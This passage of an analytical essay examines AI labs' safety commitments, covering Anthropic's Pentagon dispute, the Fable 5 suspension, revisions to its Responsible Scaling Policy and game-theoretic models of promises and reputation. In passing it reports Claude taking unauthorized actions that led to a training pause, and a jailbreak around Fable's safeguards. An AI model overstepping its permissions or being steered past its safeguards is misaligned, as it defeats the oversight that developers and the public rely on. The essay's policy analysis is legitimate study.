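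The lawyer makes a good point. The government's argument is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude for its accounts. The Justice Department later told the district court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

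### What the courts decided

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Lin blocked the sanctions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

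Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So at the start of December, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its ordinary business with contractors.

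Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic." That motive counted against them legally, but it is what the model predicts when a customer has many other suppliers watching. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have settled quietly once they had punished the company in public.

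Anthropic could afford to refuse. A loss of several billion dollars is serious, but by the summer the company was taking in more than that every quarter. A smaller lab that got half its revenue from the government might have had to give in, however sincere its limits were. Refusing was also easier if giving in wouldn't have helped. Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that accepting the terms would spare Anthropic, but the government later argued in court that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting wouldn't have spared it.

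### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Refusing the Pentagon didn't stop officials from making new demands of Anthropic. The company released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

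That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026) reports David Sacks's account of the government's side. Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

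Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. The company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that it had warned at launch that no lab could make a model impossible to jailbreak.

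Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible, unlike that of the supply chain label, but the facts unclear. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic on the technical question. *The Once and Future Fable 2* cautions that outsiders can't rule out the government's account until someone verifies the technical claims, and that a company may one day insist that a dangerous model is safe.

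Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after a 19-day shutdown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model (TechSpot,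 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

OpenAI agreed on June 26 to a staggered release in which the government had to clear each customer first, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. The administration lifted the restrictions within two weeks, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gives July 9 as the date of the full launch. A White House official denied that the government had approved the launch, saying OpenAI didn't need permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

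A government's request carries more weight when that government has just shut down a competitor's best product. One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" from then on. If so, the government's reputation for toughness worked as the theory predicts, and Anthropic's punishment influenced OpenAI. But OpenAI also faced a much milder demand, since it could serve some customers in the meantime and lost only about two weeks.

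### Whether the labs' own warnings contributed

After its April warning about Mythos Preview, Anthropic presented Fable as a safe way to use the same technology. Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards therefore seemed to have reached the dangerous model underneath. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government.

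Some commentators blame Anthropic for this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Brown (2026) in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, writes that the company "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington," though he also calls the order outrageous. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5* is more sympathetic but agrees that Anthropic invited scrutiny by warning so loudly about Mythos. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, which the order didn't provide.

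The timing suggests that the warnings weren't enough by themselves to make officials act. Officials had known about Mythos for two months, and a source close to Anthropic says they didn't object when the company told them about Fable's release. They acted within a day of hearing from Amazon. OpenAI also faced restrictions, although it hadn't warned as prominently about GPT-5.6, so a model's abilities could attract attention without prominent warnings.

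If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, officials left GPT-5.5 alone and shut down the model whose developer had warned about it. But Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, and Hegseth celebrated the Fable order online as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Anthropic's warnings probably influenced where officials drew the line and how seriously they took the jailbreak. The evidence doesn't show whether they would have left Fable alone if Anthropic had said less.

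Other labs may still decide it is safer to say less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government, and the Atlantic Council fears that companies will stop sharing results if disclosure can trigger enforcement. That risk raises K, which is what a lab loses by telling the truth in the earlier formula for declaring that a model has met a trigger.

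### The ratchet effect

A government can also learn from what a lab does voluntarily. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) modelled a planner who sets a firm's targets without knowing how productive it is. If the firm does well, the planner infers that its work is easy and demands more next time. The firm expects this and holds back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a regulator wants each lab to do as much safety testing as it can for 10 a year. A test costs some labs 1 and others 2, and the regulator can't tell which labs are which. It requires five tests, so that even the high-cost labs can comply. A low-cost lab considers doing eight, which would cost an extra 3 this year and improve its reputation by an amount worth 10. But the regulator would then realise that tests are cheap for this lab and require ten every year, which would cost the lab 5 a year more than the original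 five.

At δ = 0.5 those future costs are worth 5, which brings the total cost of the extra tests to 8. The lab runs them because it gains 10. At δ = 0.9 the future costs are worth 45, and the lab does only what the law requires. The more patient lab therefore tests less, even though it has more reason to invest in its reputation.

The regulator could avoid this by promising not to use what it learns, but it will be tempted to break that promise once it knows tests are cheap. Freixas and colleagues model a planner who can't make such a promise and so has to reward good early performance more generously to get the firm to reveal what it can do.

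The effect can reverse if the regulator applies the stricter rule to every lab. Ten tests cost the low-cost lab 10 a year but a high-cost rival 20. The low-cost lab may then be happy to show that ten are possible, which is one reason critics suspect careful labs of regulatory capture. Anthropic seems to expect such rules, since it asked lawmakers to impose a longer version of its own 14-day wait on every lab.

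The Fable settlement looks somewhat like a ratchet. Anthropic had already briefed officials before releases and chosen which organisations could use Mythos. To get Fable back, it had to coordinate on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations. But Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to ask for more, and they may only have written down what both sides already thought sensible. The evidence for a ratchet would be stronger if labs began dropping voluntary precautions for fear that officials would make them compulsory.

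### Why campaigners may pick on careful labs

Campaigners have limited money, so they want to spend it where they can win. Suppose a campaign costs 2 units and has a 40% chance of changing a lab with a reputation for caution, but only a 10% chance of changing a careless one. Success is worth 10 units at the cautious lab and 20 at the careless one, where there is more to fix. Targeting the cautious lab gains the campaigners 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 units on average, while targeting the careless one gains 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0. They therefore target the cautious lab, even though they think the careless one is worse.

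In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, the management scholars Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell examined whether large companies' reputations and claims of social responsibility predicted which of them activists would target. Activists were more likely to target companies with better reputations. A company with a good reputation has more to lose, and campaigners can judge it against its own claims.

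In a related study of 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005, McDonnell and King found that companies responded by publicising their good works more. The two results suggest a cycle in which a company answers an attack with claims that make it a better target for the next one. Reputation is hard to separate from fame, though, because newspapers give more attention to boycotts of companies their readers know.

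There are signs of the same pattern among AI labs. The coalition and the protesters who criticised Anthropic around its share sale in November chose a company known for caution as their target. The Midas Project used OpenAI's own safety plan against it.

But the four groups that sued in November named five companies with very different reputations for safety, and a share sale like Anthropic's would have attracted protesters to almost any large AI company. A handful of cases can't settle the question. A fair test would compare the number of campaigns over several years against labs of similar size and press coverage. It would also have to separate campaigns that accuse a lab of breaking its promises from those that oppose building frontier AI at all, because a lab can avoid only the first kind by keeping its word.

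## Choosing triggers and exits

A lab can keep a promise more easily if it's one the lab can carry out in bad times as well as good ones. Making the promise flexible lets the lab use its judgement, but also gives it room to make excuses. A rigid promise removes that room, but may one day force the lab into a pause that helps nobody.

### Putting a price on leaving

Governments face a similar choice with central banks. A government that wants low inflation can let a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does set interest rates, but that banker may do too little in a severe recession. Lohmann (1992) showed that the government does best if it can overrule the banker but faces a penalty for doing so that is neither zero nor prohibitive. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker can ignore political pressure. In a crisis, the banker gives way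 just enough to keep the government from stepping in, so the exit works without ever being used.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied escape clauses in trade agreements. A government that has promised low tariffs may suddenly face strong pressure to protect an industry. An escape clause lets it break the promise for a while, accept a penalty such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be large enough that governments don't use the clause every time an industry complains, but small enough that they would rather accept it than quit. Agreements with such a clause are easier to sign and last longer.

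The same reasoning applies to a lab's promise to pause. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten, the lab loses 10 by pausing. The tenth case is an emergency in which it would lose 100, perhaps because its model is needed to stop an attack. Each pause is worth 30 to the public. The lab could also abandon the promise for good and lose 80 in reputation.

| Cost of using the exit | In ordinary times | In an emergency | Average net gain to lab and public |
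| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Lab leaves | Lab leaves | 0 |
| 50 | Lab pauses | Lab pays 50 and goes ahead | 13 |
| 90 | Lab pauses | Lab abandons the promise for good | 10, then 0 after the first emergency |
| No exit, and a court enforces the pause | Lab pauses | Lab pauses | 11 |

Any fee between 10 and 80 would lead to the same decisions as a fee of 50. A fee near the bottom of that range is risky because what the lab loses by pausing varies. If a rival's launch raised the loss from an ordinary pause to 25, a lab facing a fee of 20 would skip a pause that was still worth having. The fee's recipient also matters. If the lab paid the 50 to outside safety researchers instead of losing it in reputation, the money wouldn't be wasted and the average gain would rise to 18.

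An exit fee helps outsiders who can't tell whether an emergency is real. A lab that pays 50 to avoid pausing has shown that the pause would have cost it more than 50, but not that the pause would have hurt anyone else. A lab that expects to earn 1,000 by beating a rival would pay 50 even without an emergency. A good escape clause therefore also has to describe the emergency, and the fee has to rise with what the lab stands to gain.

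### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has tried several kinds of exit in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. More capable models required higher levels, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet them.

That version had a very narrow exception. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help stop it.

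The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. These obligations gave it some reason not to use the exception, but the new condition was much easier to meet, since careless competitors are far more common than malicious actors about to destroy the world.

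Anthropic also reported in that revision where it had fallen short in the first year. It said that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version doubled the interval between tests to six months because the old schedule had led to rushed work.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it decided they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by the few employees who might be capable of it.

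Each change had a sensible explanation, but most made the policy easier to comply with. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would not have known that the exception existed.

### The rewrite of February 2026

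Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the promise to pause in Version 3.0. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, there was little support in Washington for regulation, and the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cited a RAND report that said protecting a model from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

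Competition was the other main argument. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

But version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also said that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore left its old promise by amending the policy rather than by using the escape clause, which would have required it to admit that the danger was serious and to campaign for regulation. The amendment needed the board's approval and drew heavy criticism, but it didn't require an emergency. If a policy's designer sets careful requirements for the escape clause but forgets about amendments, the developer can still leave its promise by amending the policy.

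The rewrite also removed a trigger that Anthropic's models were approaching. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 abolished the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic wasn't simply avoiding scrutiny, since it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every clearly more capable model, and it published such a report on February 10. Still, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when a lab removes a trigger it is about to reach.

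Anthropic made more revisions in April, clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit and giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, the power to request outside reviews. In May it redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The July version, 3.4, changed the trigger for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff for no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If AI tools tripled the speed of research while a chip shortage cut it to a third, overall progress would be no faster than before, so the second test wouldn't be met, however much of the work the models were doing. Anthropic defends this by arguing that progress would then probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. But if the shortage ended,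 progress could speed up very suddenly.

### What is now unilateral and what is conditional

In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most of the promises that depend on rivals are in Appendix A. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
| --- | --- |
| Any | Keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as now, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set and grade public safety goals |
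| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
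| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

Only the second and third rows contain a promise to delay, and neither applies until a model is highly capable or about to be. Even then, they leave out the case that seems most likely, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. The third row applies only if every competitor has strong protections. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time.

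Uncertainty now also favours going ahead. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Labs keep their best models and their security secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic used to have to show that an exception applied before it could lower its safeguards, whereas now somebody has to show that a condition applies before it must delay.

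The new policy does make some decisions harder to take. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors make the danger unavoidable, it must publish that reasoning and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. This resembles Lohmann's override, because a chief executive who wants to go ahead must first persuade other people. How hard that is depends on how willing the board and the trust are to refuse.

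### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Karnofsky argues that a public goal changes a company most when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's old policy required the company to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on this, and he believes it wouldn't have happened without a declared goal that everyone knew the leadership supported.

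The next level of safeguards had the opposite effect because nobody could see how to reach it. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full safeguards soon. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where he would run faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record.

A rigid goal can also lead people to work on the wrong thing. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the trouble they cause the business, because staff will follow only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable. He has a private document on when it would be right for a company to pause alone, but he doubts he could describe those circumstances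 well enough to promise a pause.

He also thinks it was better to change the policy early, because if Anthropic had waited until the promise was about to constrain it, other labs would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thinks a policy can be meaningful even if its owner can revise it, since revising this one took about a year of effort.

Anthropic has met some of its new goals, which supports his argument. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set this goal.

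But Anthropic chooses these goals and grades itself on them. If it set ten goals and had a 70% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 3% of the time. A record with no failures would therefore suggest that the goals were too easy.

### The case that Anthropic broke its word

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's own staff said about the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes an early exchange in which someone objected that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the promise to pause, printed in bold on the second page, and called such objections lazy.

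Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from this impression because it made working there socially acceptable and kept critics quiet.

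Ruben Bloom recalls an earlier case. In 2022, he says, Anthropic employees told him he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that after Anthropic abandoned that idea, the policy replaced it as the reason to trust the company.

Hubinger has since said that he only meant the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He thinks the claim that people relied on it probably has some truth, but he has seen few specific examples of who promised what and who made important decisions as a result.

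Hubinger's distinction is a fair reading of his words, but it wouldn't have helped someone deciding whether to join Anthropic much. That person would have wanted to know whether the company would stop, and "the conditions are very clear" sounds like an answer to that question. Karnofsky is right that the evidence that people relied on the promise is mostly anecdotal. But private conversations leave few records, so the lack of stronger evidence doesn't show that few people relied on it.

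The two sides agree on more than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz says almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But both think a company that breaks its promises should face consequences even when breaking them is the right decision. Otherwise it can benefit from making a promise and then drop it when keeping it becomes difficult.

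### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise, paused when it lacked the required safeguards, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something in its place. They prefer the third because they think honesty about limits is better than a promise the company won't keep.

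They came to this view after first reacting negatively, and they still see drawbacks. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a promise to pause would have caused an outcry and perhaps government action. A lab that admits the danger in a risk report and then justifies the release won't provoke the same response. They also fear that other labs will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

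The comparison is convincing if any pause must last until the safeguards are ready, which could take years. A shorter promise might have avoided the problem. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to stop training for 60 days when a model met the trigger, publish its evidence, and then decide whether to continue. Its voluntary delay in November 2026 shows that it can manage something similar.

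Karnofsky would probably object, reasonably, that even a short pause is wasted if it comes when nobody is listening. But wasting 60 days would do far less damage than wasting two years, and a promise to pause for 60 days would be much easier to believe. Williams and Freund also suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability.

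### Why a broken promise can be worse than none

People tend to judge hypocrites more harshly than those who do the same wrong openly. Jordan and colleagues (2017) ran a series of experiments to find out why. When someone condemned bad behaviour, participants took it as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and found it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. A hypocrite's condemnation therefore misleads people about how the hypocrite behaves, and participants judged hypocrites even more negatively than people who lied outright about their own conduct.

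Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern for labs. In an invented example, observers give a lab that promised to pause a 67% chance of being careful, and a lab that made no promise a 25% chance. Each lab then finds a danger and goes ahead anyway. A careful lab would do that 5% of the time if it had promised to pause, but 60% of the time if it hadn't. A careless lab would do it 80% of the time either way.

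| What the lab did | Chance that it is careful, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made no promise, then went ahead | 25% | 20% |
| Promised to pause, then went ahead | 67% | 11% |
| Promised to pause, then openly withdrew the promise before finding any danger | 67% | 50% |

The first two labs took the same action, but the one that broke a promise ends up with the worse reputation. If careless labs are twice as likely as careful ones to withdraw a promise openly, as assumed in the last row, withdrawing it damages a lab's reputation much less than breaking it would.

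Jordan and colleagues similarly found that participants didn't think badly of hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned, because those people hadn't given a false impression. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help. These findings count in favour of Anthropic's decision to announce its change in advance, but they also suggest that publishing embarrassing incident reports won't make up for the broken promise, since the reports disclose other faults.

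These experiments were about individuals, and people may expect less of companies. The timing of an admission probably matters too. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise had already made that decision when the company withdrew the promise in 2026.

A broken promise also harms people who had no part in it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another, and reports that some observers now dismiss all labs' safety commitments. Anthropic suffers only part of that harm, so concern for its reputation gives it too little reason to keep its word.

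### When a lost reputation isn't worth rebuilding

*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) shows why a lab that has lost people's trust may sensibly decide not to try to win it back with years of careful behaviour. In the model, a firm chooses in each period whether to make a costly effort, and customers decide whether to deal with it before they can see what it chose. If they deal with the firm, everyone finds out whether it made the effort, but if they stay away, people find out only some of the time.

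Suppose customers' trust is worth 10 per period and the effort costs 6, so a trusted firm that makes the effort earns 4. At δ = 0.9, earning 4 in every later period is worth 36 today, so a firm with a good reputation will spend 6 to protect those earnings.

Now suppose an identical firm has a bad reputation, and its effort has only a one in ten chance of being noticed. Spending 6 then brings an expected gain of 3.6, so the firm doesn't make the effort, and customers are right to stay away. It would make the effort only if the chance of being noticed were above one in six.

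The two firms have the same costs and are equally patient. They behave differently only because of something that happened in the past, perhaps long ago. In general, if c is the cost of effort as a share of what trust is worth, and π is the chance that outsiders notice an untrusted firm's effort, the trap exists when

δπ/(1 − δ + δπ) < c < δ.

With δ = 0.9 and π = 0.1, that means any cost between about 47% and 90% of the value of trust. Effort that costs less is worth making even with a bad reputation, and effort that costs more isn't worth making even with a good one. Levine also shows that over much of this range no other equilibrium exists, so the firm can't escape the trap by persuading people to trust it.

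The model fits a lab's reputation for keeping promises better than its reputation as a supplier. Anthropic still has customers, but they see how well its products work, not whether it would pause. The people who cared most about the promise are the most likely to stop reading its risk reports, which would give Anthropic less reason to write good ones. Outside review could help by making it more likely that somebody notices whether the reports are good.

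Mowshowitz, one of the critics still paying attention, has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and significantly hurts its own interests by doing so. A six-week delay that coincided with a jump in the share price doesn't clearly qualify, but a longer one might. A large, visible sacrifice may therefore be a better way out of the trap than years of quiet good behaviour.

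### Drafting choices and signs of failure

Anyone drafting a safety promise has to make at least eight choices, and each can go wrong in a way outsiders might notice.

| Choice | What usually works | Sign that it has gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets off the promise | A result that outsiders could check | The lab redefines the trigger as its models approach it |
| Who decides that a model has met the trigger | Someone who gains nothing from the release | Every borderline case ends in a decision to go ahead |
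| What the lab must then do | Something difficult that it could do in time | Nobody at the lab is preparing to do it |
| When the lab may make an exception | In a described emergency, at a price | The lab uses the exception routinely, or breaks the promise without using it |
| How the lab may amend the promise | With long notice for any weakening | An amendment arrives just before the promise would bind |
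| What depends on competitors | A stated default for when their conduct is unknown | The conditions for delay are never met |
| How a pause ends | With a test named in advance | The pause ends when a rival launches a better model |
| How the lab describes the promise | With the exceptions next to the promise | Staff describe it in stronger terms than the text supports |

The notice period for amendments would be easy to adopt. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a promise without advance notice. If weaker rules took effect only after six months, while stricter ones applied at once, the lab could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't escape a pause by rewriting the rule the week before. The escape clause is for real emergencies, when six months may be too long to wait.

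Conditional promises can also create legal trouble. Lawfare describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a danger test pauses and notifies the others. The other labs then pause work on similar models until they meet defined safety thresholds. Competitors who agree to stop work together may break antitrust law, and the risk depends on how firmly the scheme commits them. A pause that each lab decides on independently raises little concern.

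The conditions for ending a pause need as much care as the conditions for starting one. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather stop labs from training or releasing models until they have matching safeguards than limit their computing power, because the first approach rewards labs for building safer technology. That incentive works only if a lab knows what it has to achieve. If a pause ends on a fixed date, the lab gains nothing by finishing its safety work early.

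When Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios also reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that such temporary measures were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

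The November delay was less specific, because its end depended on whether Anthropic was satisfied with its own progress. In the essay announcing it, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders could never show that the company had broken it.

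## Making compliance visible and enforceable

Most safety promises are easier to check than Amodei's "we would stop", but outsiders still rarely see a lab's decisions directly. They see reports, leaks and accidents. Whether a lab has an incident in a given year depends partly on luck, so its record is imperfect evidence of how careful it is.

### Why reputations fade when the evidence is noisy

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-run player whose conduct others see only through noisy signals. The player is either a commitment type or an ordinary, self-interested one. They proved that an ordinary player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium if the game were played once. Observers almost certainly work out eventually which type they are facing.

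If an ordinary lab always took precautions, customers would expect the same conduct from both types, so neither a clean month nor an incident would change their minds about which type the lab is. The lab would then gain nothing by paying for precautions. An ordinary lab must therefore cut corners at least some of the time, and customers gradually learn its type from the signals.

In an invented example, a lab that takes every precaution has an incident in 10% of months, and a lab that cuts corners has one in 20%. For an observer who doesn't know which kind of lab they are watching, an incident halves the odds that it takes every precaution, and a month without one raises those odds by an eighth.

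| Chance that the lab is committed | After a clean month | After an incident | Average damage from cutting corners for a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 53% | 33% | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 91% | 82% | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 0.1 points |

The most trusted lab loses the least from a single lapse because observers blame the incident on bad luck. This makes both the first lapse and the next one tempting for the lab.

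The decline can be very slow. If the lab cuts corners every month, the probability that it is committed takes about 62 months on average to fall from 80% to 20%. If it cuts corners in only one month in ten, and observers know that ordinary labs behave this way, the same fall takes more than 5,000 months. The AI race may be over long before then. The theorem is more useful for predicting where a lab's standards will slip, which is in small things that outsiders can barely detect.

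It also doesn't contradict the earlier result that a patient player earns close to its Stackelberg payoff. Cripps and colleagues explain that that result concerns the average payoff calculated at the start of the game, when the good years are still to come.

### What keeps a reputation alive

A lab's reputation for caution can last if everyone sees exactly what the lab does, because a single lapse then exposes the lab. It can also last if the lab would behave well without a reputation to protect, for example because a fine makes each breach unprofitable. Better monitoring and legal penalties therefore preserve the reputation in different ways, and a lab may need both.

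Uncertainty about who runs the lab can also help sustain its reputation. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished". *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* examines a long-run player who may be replaced without observers noticing. If replacements are rare and the player is patient enough, reputation can keep protecting the player's payoff.

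Suppose new managers have a 10% chance of taking over each year, and observers think they are equally likely to be committed or not. If observers end one year 99% sure that a lab is committed, they start the next 94% sure. Cutting corners for a month now lowers their confidence by about 0.6 points, more than five times as much as before. The lab has a stronger reason to behave well because observers are less sure of it, though the same doubt limits how much they will ever trust it.

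### How well companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangers and protect their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

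OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its individual scores fit the lower figure.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. In most of the commitments, companies promised to act but not to publish evidence that they had, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The promises were also vague. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed only 76% of the time before discussing their differences.

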